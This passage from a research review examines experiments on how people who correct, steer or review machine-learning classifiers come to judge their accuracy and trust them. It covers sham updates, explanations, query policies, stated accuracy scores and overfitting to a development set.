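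Participants in Experiments 2 and 3 reviewed passages from history and computer science textbooks. A naive Bayes classifier labelled each passage with a subject and highlighted the five words that contributed most to its choice. The researchers trained it on only the first 70% of each book, so its training data lacked words that appear only in later chapters. They also reversed the values of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that the classifier counted them as evidence of a history book. It labelled 12 of the 15 passages correctly in each of three rounds, again an accuracy of 80%.

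One group of participants reviewed the outputs for what they thought was quality control. A second group corrected wrong labels, and a third group also replaced the highlighted words with better ones. The researchers told both correcting groups that the classifier was learning from their corrections, so these experiments brought back the confound that Experiment 1 had removed.

The analysis of Experiment 2 covered 144 Mechanical Turk workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. The analysis of Experiment 3 covered 94 computing students, and the order of the three sets of passages was balanced across participants. The kind of feedback had no significant effect in either experiment on estimated accuracy (p = 0.389 and p = 0.422) or on trust ratings (p = 0.431 and p = 0.226).

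In both Experiments 2 and 3, however, people thought the classifier was improving. Their estimates rose from each round to the next in Experiment 2, and from the first to the third in Experiment 3. The change from round to round accounted for about 17% of the variation in estimates when everyone saw the passages in the same order, but less than 5% when the researchers balanced the order. Some of the 17% may therefore reflect easier or more convincing passages in the later rounds, although the participants also differed. In the face experiment, where estimates fell slightly, the change between rounds accounted for about 2% of the variation. The researchers don't mention balancing the images in that experiment, so the decline might have a similar cause.

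### Does it matter whether the correction is a matter of opinion?

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between the face and text results to how subjective each task is. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting it means fixing an obvious fault. But people can disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history. Choosing those words may feel more like teaching the classifier their own judgment, and in the process people may come to agree with its output. The researchers cite earlier studies in which people liked systems they could adjust to their own preferences.

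People who chose words did not give higher estimates than those who only corrected labels, as they should have if giving subjective feedback raises people's opinion of a classifier. The labels were objective, since every passage came from one book or the other. Estimates also rose among people who gave no corrections, and subjective feedback can't have caused that rise.

All the participants in the text experiments, though, saw highlighted words and rated how relevant the words were. The text and image tasks also differed in several other ways.

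| | Face detector, Experiment 1 | Textbook passages, Experiments 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason shown for each output | None | Five highlighted words |
| Rating required for each output | Right or wrong | Right or wrong, and how relevant the words were |
| Outputs per round | 30 | 15 |
| Source of the errors | Boxes misplaced by hand | A deliberately flawed classifier |
| Question after each round | How accurate was it in the last round? | How likely is it to label a passage correctly? |
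| Estimates from first to last round | Fell | Rose |

Any of these differences could have contributed. People answer the question about the last round from memory, but they may answer the question about a passage partly by predicting. Someone who assumes that programs improve with use might give higher and higher answers to the second question without misremembering anything.

The difference between the tasks could also be due to effort rather than subjectivity. In the image task, participants had to do extra work only when a label was wrong. In the text tasks, they had to read each passage and rate its highlighted words even when the label was correct, and correcting a label took little more effort than confirming it. Errors should therefore stand out less in memory in the text tasks.

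The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly and that only the text tasks included something like an explanation. So although the contrast between the tasks shows that beliefs can drift in either direction while accuracy stays constant, it doesn't identify the cause. A better test would give everyone the same passages and separately vary whether the highlighted words are visible and whether people correct labels or words.

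### Seeing the reasons with and without a way to respond

Smith-Renner and colleagues varied explanations and feedback separately. In two experiments with 180 people each, participants imagined they were deciding whether to use a classifier to sort their boss's emails. Half saw the three words that most influenced each prediction. Within each half, some people gave the classifier no feedback, some confirmed or corrected its labels, and some told it which three words it should use.

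The two experiments differed in the classifier's true accuracy. In one, the weak classifier from the start of this section had learned from 16 emails and got 15 of the 20 displayed emails right. In the other, a stronger classifier had learned from 200 emails and got 94.4% of the test set and 18 of the 20 displayed emails right. Across the two experiments, the researchers varied steering, display and true accuracy. They asked participants to rate their trust and the classifier's accuracy, but not to estimate its accuracy as a percentage.

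The researchers told people who gave feedback that the classifier would use it once they had finished all 20 emails, and then showed them no more predictions. This sham update was milder than the one with the face detector, because nobody saw the classifier repeat a mistake after supposedly learning from it.

With the weak classifier, both kinds of feedback raised trust ratings compared with no feedback. The opposite happened with the face detector in 2020, and the difference in procedure may explain why. Here, people rated whether they would trust the model to categorise their boss's emails, and by then they expected it to include their input. Of the people who had suggested words, 76% expected the classifier to improve, compared with 59% of those who had corrected labels and 47% of those who had given no feedback. The researchers later found that the feedback would have raised accuracy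 by 7 to 10 points, so some extra trust in the future classifier was reasonable.

The evidence on perceived accuracy is inconsistent. Participants rated how much they agreed that the model "is able to distinguish between hockey and baseball emails". The researchers report that people who suggested words gave lower ratings than people who gave no feedback, but earlier in the same paper they say that feedback made people think the model was more accurate. Their chart of the answers fits the earlier summary better. When the groups with and without explanations are combined, 85% of those who suggested words agreed with the statement, compared with 80% of those who gave no feedback and 95% of those who corrected labels. The average rating could still have been lower among those who suggested words if they agreed less strongly, so the direction of this effect is doubtful.

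Explanations lowered trust in the weak classifier and made people more frustrated with it. Of the people who saw explanations but could give no feedback, 73% agreed that using it would frustrate them, compared with 23% of those who suggested words without seeing explanations. After training on 16 emails, the classifier often relied on words that had little to do with either sport, and the highlighting made this obvious. Explanations did not significantly change perceived accuracy, so people seem to have lost trust for other reasons. Their lower trust wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a classifier that gets emails right by relying on irrelevant words may do worse on other emails.

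With the strong classifier, neither explanations nor feedback had a clear overall effect on trust, but people who had to suggest words without seeing the classifier's own words trusted it less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback. Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

Participants noticed that the strong classifier was better. On average, they rated its ability to tell the sports apart at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for the weak one, and their trust in it at 5.1, compared with 4.1. Their expectations of improvement were less well founded. On a scale where 4 meant no change, their ratings averaged 5.2 for the weak classifier and 5.0 for the strong one, but the same amount of feedback would have raised the strong classifier's accuracy by only 0.7 points with labels or 1.4 points with words.

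Renner (2020), in *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, the dissertation that includes both experiments, says that participants who corrected an email's label should have expected the classifier to get that email right next time. Those who told it which words matter should have expected it to get similar emails right as well, and those who gave no feedback should have expected no change. Participants working with the weak classifier did not make these distinctions. Of those who gave feedback, 82% thought it would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong, and their predictions for a similar email followed the same pattern whichever kind of feedback they had given. People who steer a classifier's training may therefore believe that one correction has fixed a whole class of errors.

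### When people can adjust the output but not the model

The best-known evidence that control makes people more favourable towards algorithms comes from forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict high school students' scores on a mathematics test from nine facts about each student. Participants earned more for closer predictions. They could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and everyone learned in advance that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

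In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles, and 71% when the limit was 5 or 10. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can remove little of a typical error of 17.5, so people apparently wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct it.

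Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar effect with 280 people who forecast hourly bike rentals. The model was off by about 80 bikes on average. When people had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes. The researchers also showed some participants charts of how weather, time of day and other factors affected the model's forecasts. The charts made no significant difference to how many people chose the model (63.9% with charts, 60.2% without).

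These results measure how much people relied on the model, and are weaker evidence about whether they thought it was more accurate. In their first two studies, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the model's average error and rate their confidence in it. They report no interesting differences between the groups. Giving people control changed their reliance on the model by more than 20 percentage points but had little effect on their beliefs about its accuracy.

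A third study, with 818 people, did find a difference in belief. Participants made 10 forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for 10 more. By the end, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts in the first round rated its accuracy more favourably, relative to their own, than people who had to accept them unchanged. But a lower opinion of their own forecasting would produce the same result. People who could not adjust the forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they had no early feedback on how difficult the task was.

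People who could adjust the model relied on it more, and its accuracy mostly justified this. In the first study, people who could not adjust the model made larger errors on average because more of them rejected it. In the second round of the third study, people who used only their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model's forecasts unchanged and 17.9 for those who adjusted them by up to 10. These results agree with the first study, but people chose their own methods, so the differences may partly reflect who chose each one.

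There are good reasons why people might be harsh on a face detector they correct but more willing to use a forecasting model they adjust. A misplaced box is easy to see, and deleting it draws attention to a mistake that a person would not have made. Someone who raises a student's predicted score by 5 percentiles doesn't yet know whether the original forecast was wrong. She also knows the model's average error, whereas Honeycutt's participants had to estimate the face detector's accuracy from memory.

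The experiments also measured different things. Honeycutt's participants never had to decide whether to use the face detector, so their lower estimates might not have stopped them from relying on it. The forecasters did decide whether to use a model, but they could change only its individual forecasts. The model itself stayed the same, and the researchers never told them it was learning.

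## Experiments that vary what people see

Iuzzolino and colleagues varied which of a classifier's outputs people saw and how the screen presented them, whereas Honeycutt and colleagues varied what people did with the outputs. The researchers had all 605 participants check the labels assigned by a dog-breed classifier and told them all that it was learning from their answers. No other experiment comes closer to testing whether a display misleads people who believe they are steering a classifier.

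### Training on easy or hard images

Iuzzolino and colleagues simulated the classifier. They first asked people on Mechanical Turk to identify dog breeds in photographs at four levels of reduced resolution. They then used the share of people who identified each photograph correctly as the classifier's confidence for that photograph. If 75% of people were correct, the classifier's confidence was 75%, and it gave the right label with a probability of 75%. Its confidence was well calibrated by design, which rules out misleading numbers as a cause of misjudgment.

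In the main experiment, each participant began by reviewing 25 images and confirming or changing the label on each. One of five query policies chose these images: only low-confidence images, only high-confidence images, a random mix, or a mix sorted from low to high or from high to low. Each participant also had one of seven displays:

- the label alone;
- the confidence as a percentage;
- one bar showing the confidence;
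- two bars, one for each possible label;
- a scatter plot of the 25 images by confidence;
- the same scatter plot with a curve showing where the images were concentrated;
- a t-SNE map of the images.

After a sham update of about 10 seconds, participants judged 25 test images. Every test set had the same mix of high-confidence and low-confidence images, and all participants now saw only the label.

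| Images shown during training | Labels changed in the test | Trust rating during the test (out of 7) | Trust rating afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only high confidence | 11% | 5.89 | 4.87 |
| Random mix | 17% | 5.68 | 4.50 |
| From high to low | 17% | 5.51 | 4.55 |
| From low to high | 18% | 5.62 | 4.46 |
| Only low confidence | 22% | 5.23 | 3.98 |

On all three measures, people who had trained on only low-confidence images differed significantly from every other group. They also rated the system as more deceptive than people who had trained on only high-confidence images did (3.38 compared with 2.88 out of 7). These results are the opposite of what Iuzzolino and colleagues write in their discussion, where they say the high-confidence policy made people feel deceived and trust the system less.

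The test images came from the same distribution in every group and had no display beside them. People still relied on equally accurate outputs to different degrees, so the differences must come from the examples they saw during training, which the experimenters had chosen.

The experiment doesn't show which group was right, because nobody estimated the classifier's accuracy. The average confidence across the three sets of photographs was about 78%, which suggests that about 22% of the test labels were wrong. People who had trained on low-confidence images changed 22% of the labels, while people who had trained on high-confidence images changed half as many. But Iuzzolino and colleagues don't report whether people changed the labels that were actually wrong. Someone who changed 22% of the labels at random would have the right error rate, but most of the labels she changed would have been correct.

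Several things may explain why training on hard images lowered trust. Low-confidence labels were wrong more often, so these participants had seen more errors. If they took the images as typical, they would have underestimated the classifier's accuracy, as in the arithmetic about hard messages. They may also have got into the habit of changing labels. Finally, the trust rating during the test averaged three questions, one of which asked how confident people were in their own decision, so the lower rating may partly reflect self-doubt after working through 25 images of barely recognisable dogs.

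Iuzzolino and colleagues suggest that first impressions also mattered, because people who saw images sorted from high to low confidence trusted the system more than people who saw only low-confidence images. But the first group also saw easier images. Comparing the two sorted groups is a fairer test of anchoring, because they saw the same kind of mix in opposite orders. These groups changed 17% and 18% of the labels. Their trust ratings differed by about 0.1 points, with one group higher during the test and the other higher afterward. The researchers report no significant difference between the two groups, so this comparison shows little sign of anchoring.

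### Why showing the confidence did not help

Participants who saw the classifier's confidence could have used it to correct for the choice of images. Someone who saw "55%" beside one photograph after another could have worked out that these were the classifier's hardest cases. If people had reasoned this way, showing the confidence should have narrowed the gap in judged accuracy between those who trained on hard images and those who trained on easy ones.

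The gap between people who saw hard images and people who saw easy ones stayed wide. With a percentage on the screen during training, the hard-image group later changed 22% of the test labels, compared with 9% for the easy-image group. The figures were 25% and 13% with a single bar, 24% and 14% with the scatter plot and curve, and 23% and 8% with the t-SNE map. Across all seven displays together, the gap was 11 points.

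The researchers found that the display mattered only in combination with the query policy, and only for the measures taken during the test. Even this finding is uncertain, because the 605 people were divided among 35 combinations, or about 17 in each. The analysis also appears to count every answer as a separate observation, although one person's 25 answers are likely to resemble each other. This would make small differences between displays look more certain than they are. The evidence for an effect of the query policy is stronger because the effect also appears in the ratings that each person gave once, at the end.

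### Explaining the model to the person who trains it

The low-confidence policy, which produced the lowest trust in the dog-breed experiment, resembles uncertainty sampling, in which a classifier requests labels for the examples it classifies with the least confidence. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested whether explanations help people judge such a classifier. They used a real model that retrained after every label, compared different displays and measured the model's true accuracy. However, they asked people to rate their trust in the model, not to estimate its accuracy.

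The task was to decide from a census record whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The analysis covered 36 Mechanical Turk workers in three groups of 12. One group saw only the person's record, with details such as age, education and occupation, and labeled it. Another also saw the model's prediction and said whether it was right. The third saw the record, the prediction and a bar chart of the five details that had counted most for or against a high income.

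Each participant trained two models in random order, giving each one 20 labels. The early model started with two labelled examples and an accuracy of 50% to 55%. The late model had already learned from 200 more examples. By the end, the early models classified 64% to 67% of the held-out records correctly, depending on the group, and the late models about 80%. After training each model, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they would trust it in use.

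People who saw the bar charts trusted the late model more than the early one (average ratings of 2.99 and 2.42). The difference was 0.70 points higher than among people who saw only the records (p = 0.03). Showing the prediction without a chart had no such effect. Ghai and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people calibrate their trust. The ratings did move in the right direction, but the charts seem mainly to have lowered trust in the weak early model, much as the highlighted words did in the email experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues.

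The records people saw help explain why those without charts missed the improvement. As the model learned, it kept presenting the records that were hardest for it to classify, which were hard for people too. In the group that saw predictions without charts, participants' labels agreed with the model's predictions 58.3% of the time for the early model and 55.8% for the late one, even though accuracy on the held-out records rose by more than 16 points. Anyone who judged the model by how often they agreed with it would have thought its accuracy was flat or falling slightly.

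### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

The bar charts made some participants less accurate. Ghai and colleagues used 20 practice records to measure how well each person could do the task alone. Among people who did well in practice, those who saw charts gave more accurate labels than those who saw only predictions. Among people who did poorly, those who saw charts gave less accurate labels and agreed with more of the model's wrong predictions (p = 0.05 for the difference between people who did well and people who did poorly). The researchers describe this as anchoring on the model's answer.

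This kind of anchoring could distort both the training and the user's opinion of it. If she confirms a wrong prediction, the model learns the error, and she counts the prediction as a success, which raises her estimate of the model's accuracy. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), which reviews research on how people perceive classification mistakes, describes a study in which non-expert annotators often accepted wrong predictions as valid, so the system seemed more accurate to them than it was. In the income experiment, the anchoring did not measurably harm the model's learning.

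Even so, the 12 people who saw charts could partly tell good reasoning from bad. For both the early and the late model, they rated the explanations of correct predictions higher than those of wrong ones. This is evidence that they judged case by case, which an overall trust rating can't show.

Ghai and colleagues also found differences between users. People with no knowledge of AI gave the model especially high trust ratings when they saw only the records, and more moderate ones when they saw charts. People who dislike effortful thinking were less satisfied when they had charts to read. These findings need repeating with more people, because 11 of the 36 participants (about 31%) had no knowledge of AI, which is fewer than four per group on average. The researchers also started with many combinations of user and display and dropped those that were not significant, which tends to leave in some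 chance results.

### Showing similar examples to people who do not train the model

Participants in the other display experiments did not steer a classifier, so these studies can show how a display affects belief or reliance, but not whether that effect changes when people have trained the model themselves.

*How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 33 staff members at a research laboratory identified leaves with the help of a classifier that was 71% accurate. The classifier suggested one of ten species, and participants chose whether to follow the suggestion. The researchers measured whether participants followed correct suggestions and rejected wrong ones. In some conditions, participants also saw similar leaves from the training data, arranged in a grid, a tree or a network. The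 leaves appeared either as photographs or as rose charts, which are circular charts whose petals show measurements such as a leaf's elongation.

Yang and colleagues counted a decision as appropriate trust if the person followed a correct suggestion or rejected a wrong one. They called following a wrong suggestion overtrust and rejecting a correct one undertrust. This measure can detect a display that only makes people accept suggestions more often, because it would reduce undertrust but increase overtrust.

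People made better decisions with every version of the display than with no examples. In one reported comparison, appropriate trust rose by 0.84 standard deviations, and in another, overtrust fell by 1.01. Appropriate trust was 1.90 standard deviations higher with photographs than with rose charts. With photographs, people made nearly perfect decisions even though the classifier was wrong on about a quarter of the leaves.

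The rose charts explained the classifier more faithfully, because they showed the measurements it used. The photographs contained details it did not use. The photographs probably helped because people could compare the leaves and check the answer themselves, without learning anything about how the classifier worked. This is a reason to show people who train a classifier examples they can judge at a glance. Such examples will help less if the items are hard for people to judge too, as the income records were.

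People's preferences were a poor guide to which display helped them most. With rose charts, most participants preferred the grid and rated it the easiest to understand, but they made better decisions with the tree. Participants also learned after every decision whether the classifier had been right, and this feedback strongly changed their stated trust. Without it, they would have had less information to correct their first impressions, so the benefits might have been smaller.

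In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Participants' confidence in their decisions rose over the three stages, but the explanation did not make those decisions more accurate. They got 49.8% of the questions right after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% right after seeing the explanation.

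If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as it had been before, participants would have done much better by accepting every answer it gave. When the AI disagreed with a participant's initial answer, the odds of switching fell by about 42% for each extra point of initial confidence. People who train a classifier usually think they know the right labels, so they may be at least as reluctant to change their answers.

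### How the last plot affects the next one

The order in which people see displays can also affect how they judge them. Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair (2018), in *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization*, ran five studies with 726 participants after exclusions. Participants rated how well two groups of coloured dots were separated in scatter plots. People make the same kind of judgment when they use a map of the data to guess how easily a model can tell two categories apart, though the task in these studies involved no classifier.

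In the fourth study, 243 people rated a plot with either clearly separated or completely mixed groups, and then an ambiguous plot. Those who saw the clearly separated plot first rated the ambiguous one as less separated than the others did. They seem to have judged the second plot against the first.

The fifth study found a small effect in the other direction. Sixty-four people rated long series of random plots, and the researchers analysed 28,544 of their ratings. They fitted this equation, which predicts a rating from 1 to 5 from the distance between the centres of the two groups:

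rating = 0.613 + 0.996 × current distance + 0.073 × previous distance

The previous plot therefore affected the rating about 7% as much as the plot on the screen. The distances ranged from 0 to 4, so changing the previous plot could move the next rating by at most 4 × 0.073, or about 0.3 points. In a long session, this bias is too small to explain a serious misjudgment.

The fourth study is more relevant to the start of a training session, when the user has seen few maps and has no settled standard for judging them. She may judge later maps too harshly if her first one shows two clearly separated clusters, or be too impressed by a modest improvement if it shows a single mixed cluster. The studies measured only how separated the dots looked, so we don't know whether this would change her estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

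### A stated score against a score from experience

A user who starts with someone else's model often knows its reported accuracy. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much weight people give that figure after using the model. Participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events had wanted to see their date again. They made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their own. After 20 events, a screen showed them their own accuracy and the model's so far. They then judged 20 more.

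The first experiment had 1,994 participants. The researchers gave some of them no accuracy figure and told the others that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier data. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models to match them, all of which made identical predictions for the 40 events in the experiment. Everyone therefore saw the same predictions, and everyone's feedback screen showed that the model had been right 80% of the time.

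Before that feedback screen, people who had seen a high stated accuracy followed the model more. Yin and colleagues counted how often people who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and about 1.4% afterwards. For trust ratings, it explained about 5% of the variation before and less than 1% afterwards. The effect of the stated accuracy remained statistically significant after the feedback.

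People had good reason to keep giving the stated figure some weight. A score on 20 events has a standard error of about 9 percentage points when true accuracy is 80%. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 80% or less on 20 random events about 13% of the time. Someone who was told "90%" and then saw "80%" could sensibly believe that the model's true accuracy was between the two.

In the second experiment, 757 people saw a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, followed by feedback that the model had been right either 55% or 100% of the time. The stated figure still affected how often people followed the model when the feedback showed 100%, but the researchers no longer found a significant effect when it showed 55%. This was also reasonable, because the earlier data evidently did not resemble the events these participants saw. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 11 or fewer of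 20 random events right less than once in 10,000 attempts.

A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed. For the first 20 events, the model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time. For the next 20, everyone saw the same predictions. People followed these predictions more often if the model had done well on the first 20, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. In this experiment, the stated accuracy mattered at every level of observed accuracy, including 55%. Yin and colleagues think the wider gap between 50% and 90% made this effect easier to detect.

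These experiments suggest that people respond sensibly to a fair score. But they measured reliance and trust ratings, so they can't show whether anyone estimated accuracy correctly. Participants also saw the "observed" accuracy as a number on a screen, so they didn't have to work it out from memory, as someone training a message sorter without a test set would.

Yin and colleagues also looked at why people in the first experiment followed the model more after the feedback, even if they had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. The best explanation was that people compared the model with themselves. Only 3.4% of participants had been at least as accurate as the model, so nearly everyone learned from the feedback that the model was better at the task. Someone who sorts her own email would probably conclude that she is better than the classifier, because she decides which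 label is correct and the classifier can at best agree with her.

Simply showing people an accuracy score can also raise their trust. In the deception-detection experiments in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted a machine's predictions more when they saw a statement of its accuracy, even if the stated figure was only 50%, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. The effect of the 50% statement almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency. Some participants had apparently treated a precise number as a sign of quality without considering what it meant.

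### When people can learn from confidence values

Confidence values seem to affect trust less than overall scores do. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed people a model's stated accuracy, its accuracy in use and its confidence in each prediction. Nizri and colleagues summarise this line of work as finding that the level of confidence had little effect on trust and that both kinds of accuracy had a larger effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that how much the confidence mattered depended on the quality of the explanation.

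Ignoring confidence values can protect people from inaccurate ones, but it also wastes accurate ones, so it would be better to learn how far to trust them. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people can do this. Participants saw only an AI's confidence and had to predict whether its answer was right. For some, the confidence values were reasonable. For others, they were too high, too low or reversed, so that the AI was right more often when its confidence was low. The AI was right 50% of the time in every version, so participants could not do well by always expecting it to be right. With experience, they learned to use the values to predict whether the AI was right.

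In that experiment, the relation between confidence and correctness stayed the same within each version, so people could learn it. That relation is less stable in a classifier that is still being trained, because each update can change how often predictions made with 75% confidence are correct.

### Estimates checked against true accuracy

Most of the experiments above measured trust ratings or reliance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) also asked people to estimate a classifier's accuracy and compared their estimates with its actual performance. The 418 British participants, none of whom trained the classifier, reviewed its judgments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, the screen showed scores for the likelihood of melanoma and for how familiar the image was to the model, along with a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the result.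 Participants earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

Everyone saw the same display, but the researchers varied the introduction and the set of 15 lesions. Some participants saw no examples beforehand, and others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of a lesion could change the system's prediction a great deal.

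Only the warning about this weakness reliably improved the match between people's judgments of individual cases and the system's performance. People who knew about the weakness may have looked at each case more carefully. Or the warning may have lowered everyone's estimates by a similar amount, which would bring them closer to the truth if people had been too optimistic. If so, a warning would make estimates less accurate where people already underestimate a classifier.

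The set of 15 lesions people saw explained much more of the variation in their judgments than the introduction did. This fits the dog-breed experiment, in which the choice of images mattered more than the display. In the lesion experiment, though, the sets also differed in how many predictions were correct, so some of the variation may have been justified.

Participants hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate. This is some evidence that trust ratings roughly reflect how accurate people think a prediction is, at least when they answer all three questions about the same case.

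Ventura and colleagues expected people's judgments to improve over the 15 cases, but found no improvement. This is probably because participants were never told the correct diagnosis and, as laypeople, could seldom work it out from the picture. In the speed-dating experiments, people changed how much they relied on the model after a single screen of results. Someone using a message sorter is better placed to judge its accuracy than the people judging skin lesions, because she knows the right label for almost every message she opens.

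## Studies in which the model really retrains

When a model really retrains, its user can change something and see whether the classifier responds, which is evidence a sham update can't provide. People care about this kind of evidence, as *From Attribution to Action* (2026) illustrates. Its eight participants first looked at explanations of a neural network's predictions, then used a tool that let them change the network's internal signals and watch the prediction change. After seeing only the explanations, which they found plausible, two participants expressed strong trust. Once they had the tool, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. The tool may not be the only reason, because everyone saw the explanations first. One participant still thought two tasks were too few and wanted scores on a full test set, which was sensible because a model can respond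 to every change without becoming more accurate.

The drawback of real retraining is that the user's belief and the classifier's accuracy change together, so a user who trusts her classifier more may have a better one. Belief also affects accuracy, because a user who thinks the classifier is good enough stops steering it. In *AI2T* (2024), people taught a computer agent to work as a tutor, and the screen showed the agent's confidence on each problem. One participant said they would have stopped sooner if they hadn't seen low confidence on problems they thought the agent had mastered. The display changed that participant's opinion of the agent and probably also how good the agent became.

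Real models also tend to make most of their mistakes early, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of the mistakes from that of their timing. The timing may matter little. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two experiments with 713 people that simulated correcting a model's explanations. The order of correct and wrong explanations had a small effect on how often people agreed with the model within a session, and no detectable effect from one session to the next.

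### A score against a word's meaning

Wu and colleagues studied how people use a displayed score to steer a model's training. They began without a real model so that they could control the score. Each of 100 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 56 words was relevant for telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The screen showed the word, ten review snippets containing it, and two scores between 50 and 100 for the model's supposed performance with and without the word.

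The researchers had made up the scores. They paired words of every emotional strength with every size of score difference, so the scores often contradicted common sense. For example, the screen showed a score of 52 with the word "amazing" and 94 without it. Participants knew that the scores were estimates that could be wrong, but they thought a real model had produced them.

This equation describes their choices:

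log-odds of choosing "relevant" = −1.301 + 1.061*S* + 3.464*P* − 0.621*SP*

*S* is how far the score favoured keeping the word, and *P* is how strongly positive or negative the word is according to a sentiment dictionary. The researchers rescaled both. Assuming that each has a maximum of 1, which fits how they interpret the equation, it gives these probabilities:

| Word | Score on the screen | Probability of choosing "relevant" |
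|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No difference | 21% |
| Neutral | Strongly favours keeping it | 44% |
| Strongly emotional | No difference | 90% |
| Strongly emotional | Strongly favours dropping it | 85% |

People relied on the score mostly when the word's meaning gave them little guidance. They took longer to decide when the meaning and the score disagreed. In a survey afterwards, they rated the importance of their own knowledge at 4.03 out of 5, the importance of the score at 3.24, and the score's accuracy at 2.95. Those who thought the score more accurate also tended to consider it more important (a correlation of 0.63).

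### Fifty-six decisions with a real model

In the second study, 25 students and researchers with some training in machine learning made the same kind of decision about a real model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each participant's model learned from 400 film reviews, and the scores on the screen came from a development set of another 100. A test set of 2,500 reviews was kept for the end.

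The model started with about 6,460 words and short phrases. Participants saw the 56 most informative ones, one at a time. For each, the program trained one model with the word and one without it, and showed how well each did on the development set. If the participant rejected the word, the program removed it, and the next decision started from the reduced model.

The score was F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of reviews labelled positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of positive reviews that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

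F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 80% and a recall of 70% therefore has an F1 of about 0.75.

Over the 56 decisions, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test set. The development score started slightly below the test score and ended 0.044 above it. Someone who trusted the development score on the screen would have thought the classifier had improved by four points, when it had not improved on the test set.

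It is less certain that steering made the classifiers worse. The average change in test F1 was −0.011, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Wu and colleagues report that the 95% confidence interval includes zero and that the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.230). These figures seem inconsistent, because with 25 participants, that average and standard deviation would normally give an interval of about −0.019 to −0.003, which excludes zero. One of the published numbers may be wrong, but none of them is evidence that participants improved their classifiers on average.

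Some people did improve their classifiers, though their scores went up and down. The researchers found nothing that distinguished these people from the rest and suspect they were lucky.

The participants' removals matched the score only slightly more often than chance. On average, they removed 28.3 words, and removal gave the higher score for 14.2 of those. Removal gave the higher score for 25.8 of the 56 words overall, so about 13 matches would be expected by chance. The scores for keeping and removing a word typically differed by four or five points. That is implausibly large for one word out of thousands, so most of the difference was probably noise from retraining the forest and from scoring it on only 100 reviews. A slight preference for the higher score, repeated over 56 decisions, may have been enough to fit the model to the development set. This resembles picking the best of many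 noisy scores, except that each choice also determined which models came next.

### Did the practitioners believe the score?

The practitioners rated the score's importance at only 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their own knowledge of the words. They also thought the score was less accurate than the Mechanical Turk workers did. Their choices still followed the score somewhat (p = 0.008), so it influenced them more than they realised or admitted.

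The study varied steering and measured both the displayed score and performance on new data, but it never asked participants how accurate they thought the finished classifier was. Its only measure of belief was the survey about the score. The study therefore shows that a display can become misleading as people use it, but not whether it misled these participants. Their low opinion of the score suggests that many would not have trusted the final 0.807.

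People building a classifier for their own use might respond differently. Wu and colleagues were surprised that practitioners paid so little attention to the score, because people in earlier research had valued such scores highly. They suggest that participants in an artificial task may do what they think they should, while people solving a problem of their own may care more about performance. Paying more attention to the score could make overfitting worse.

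### Simulated users

To find out whether the result depended on film reviews or random forests, Wu and colleagues simulated 97,200 sessions. They used film reviews, tweets and emails, with three dataset sizes and three learning algorithms. They also varied how strongly each algorithm favoured simple models and how the simulated user edited the features. Some simulated users accepted a change only if it raised the development score, some judged changes by the emotional strength of the words, and some combined the two as the practitioners had. Each session continued until the simulated user had rejected 1,000 proposed changes in a row.

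None of the three rules reliably changed average F1 on the test set. A simulated user who accepts only changes that raise the development score can only see that score rise, so this display would have shown steady progress without a reliable average gain on new data.

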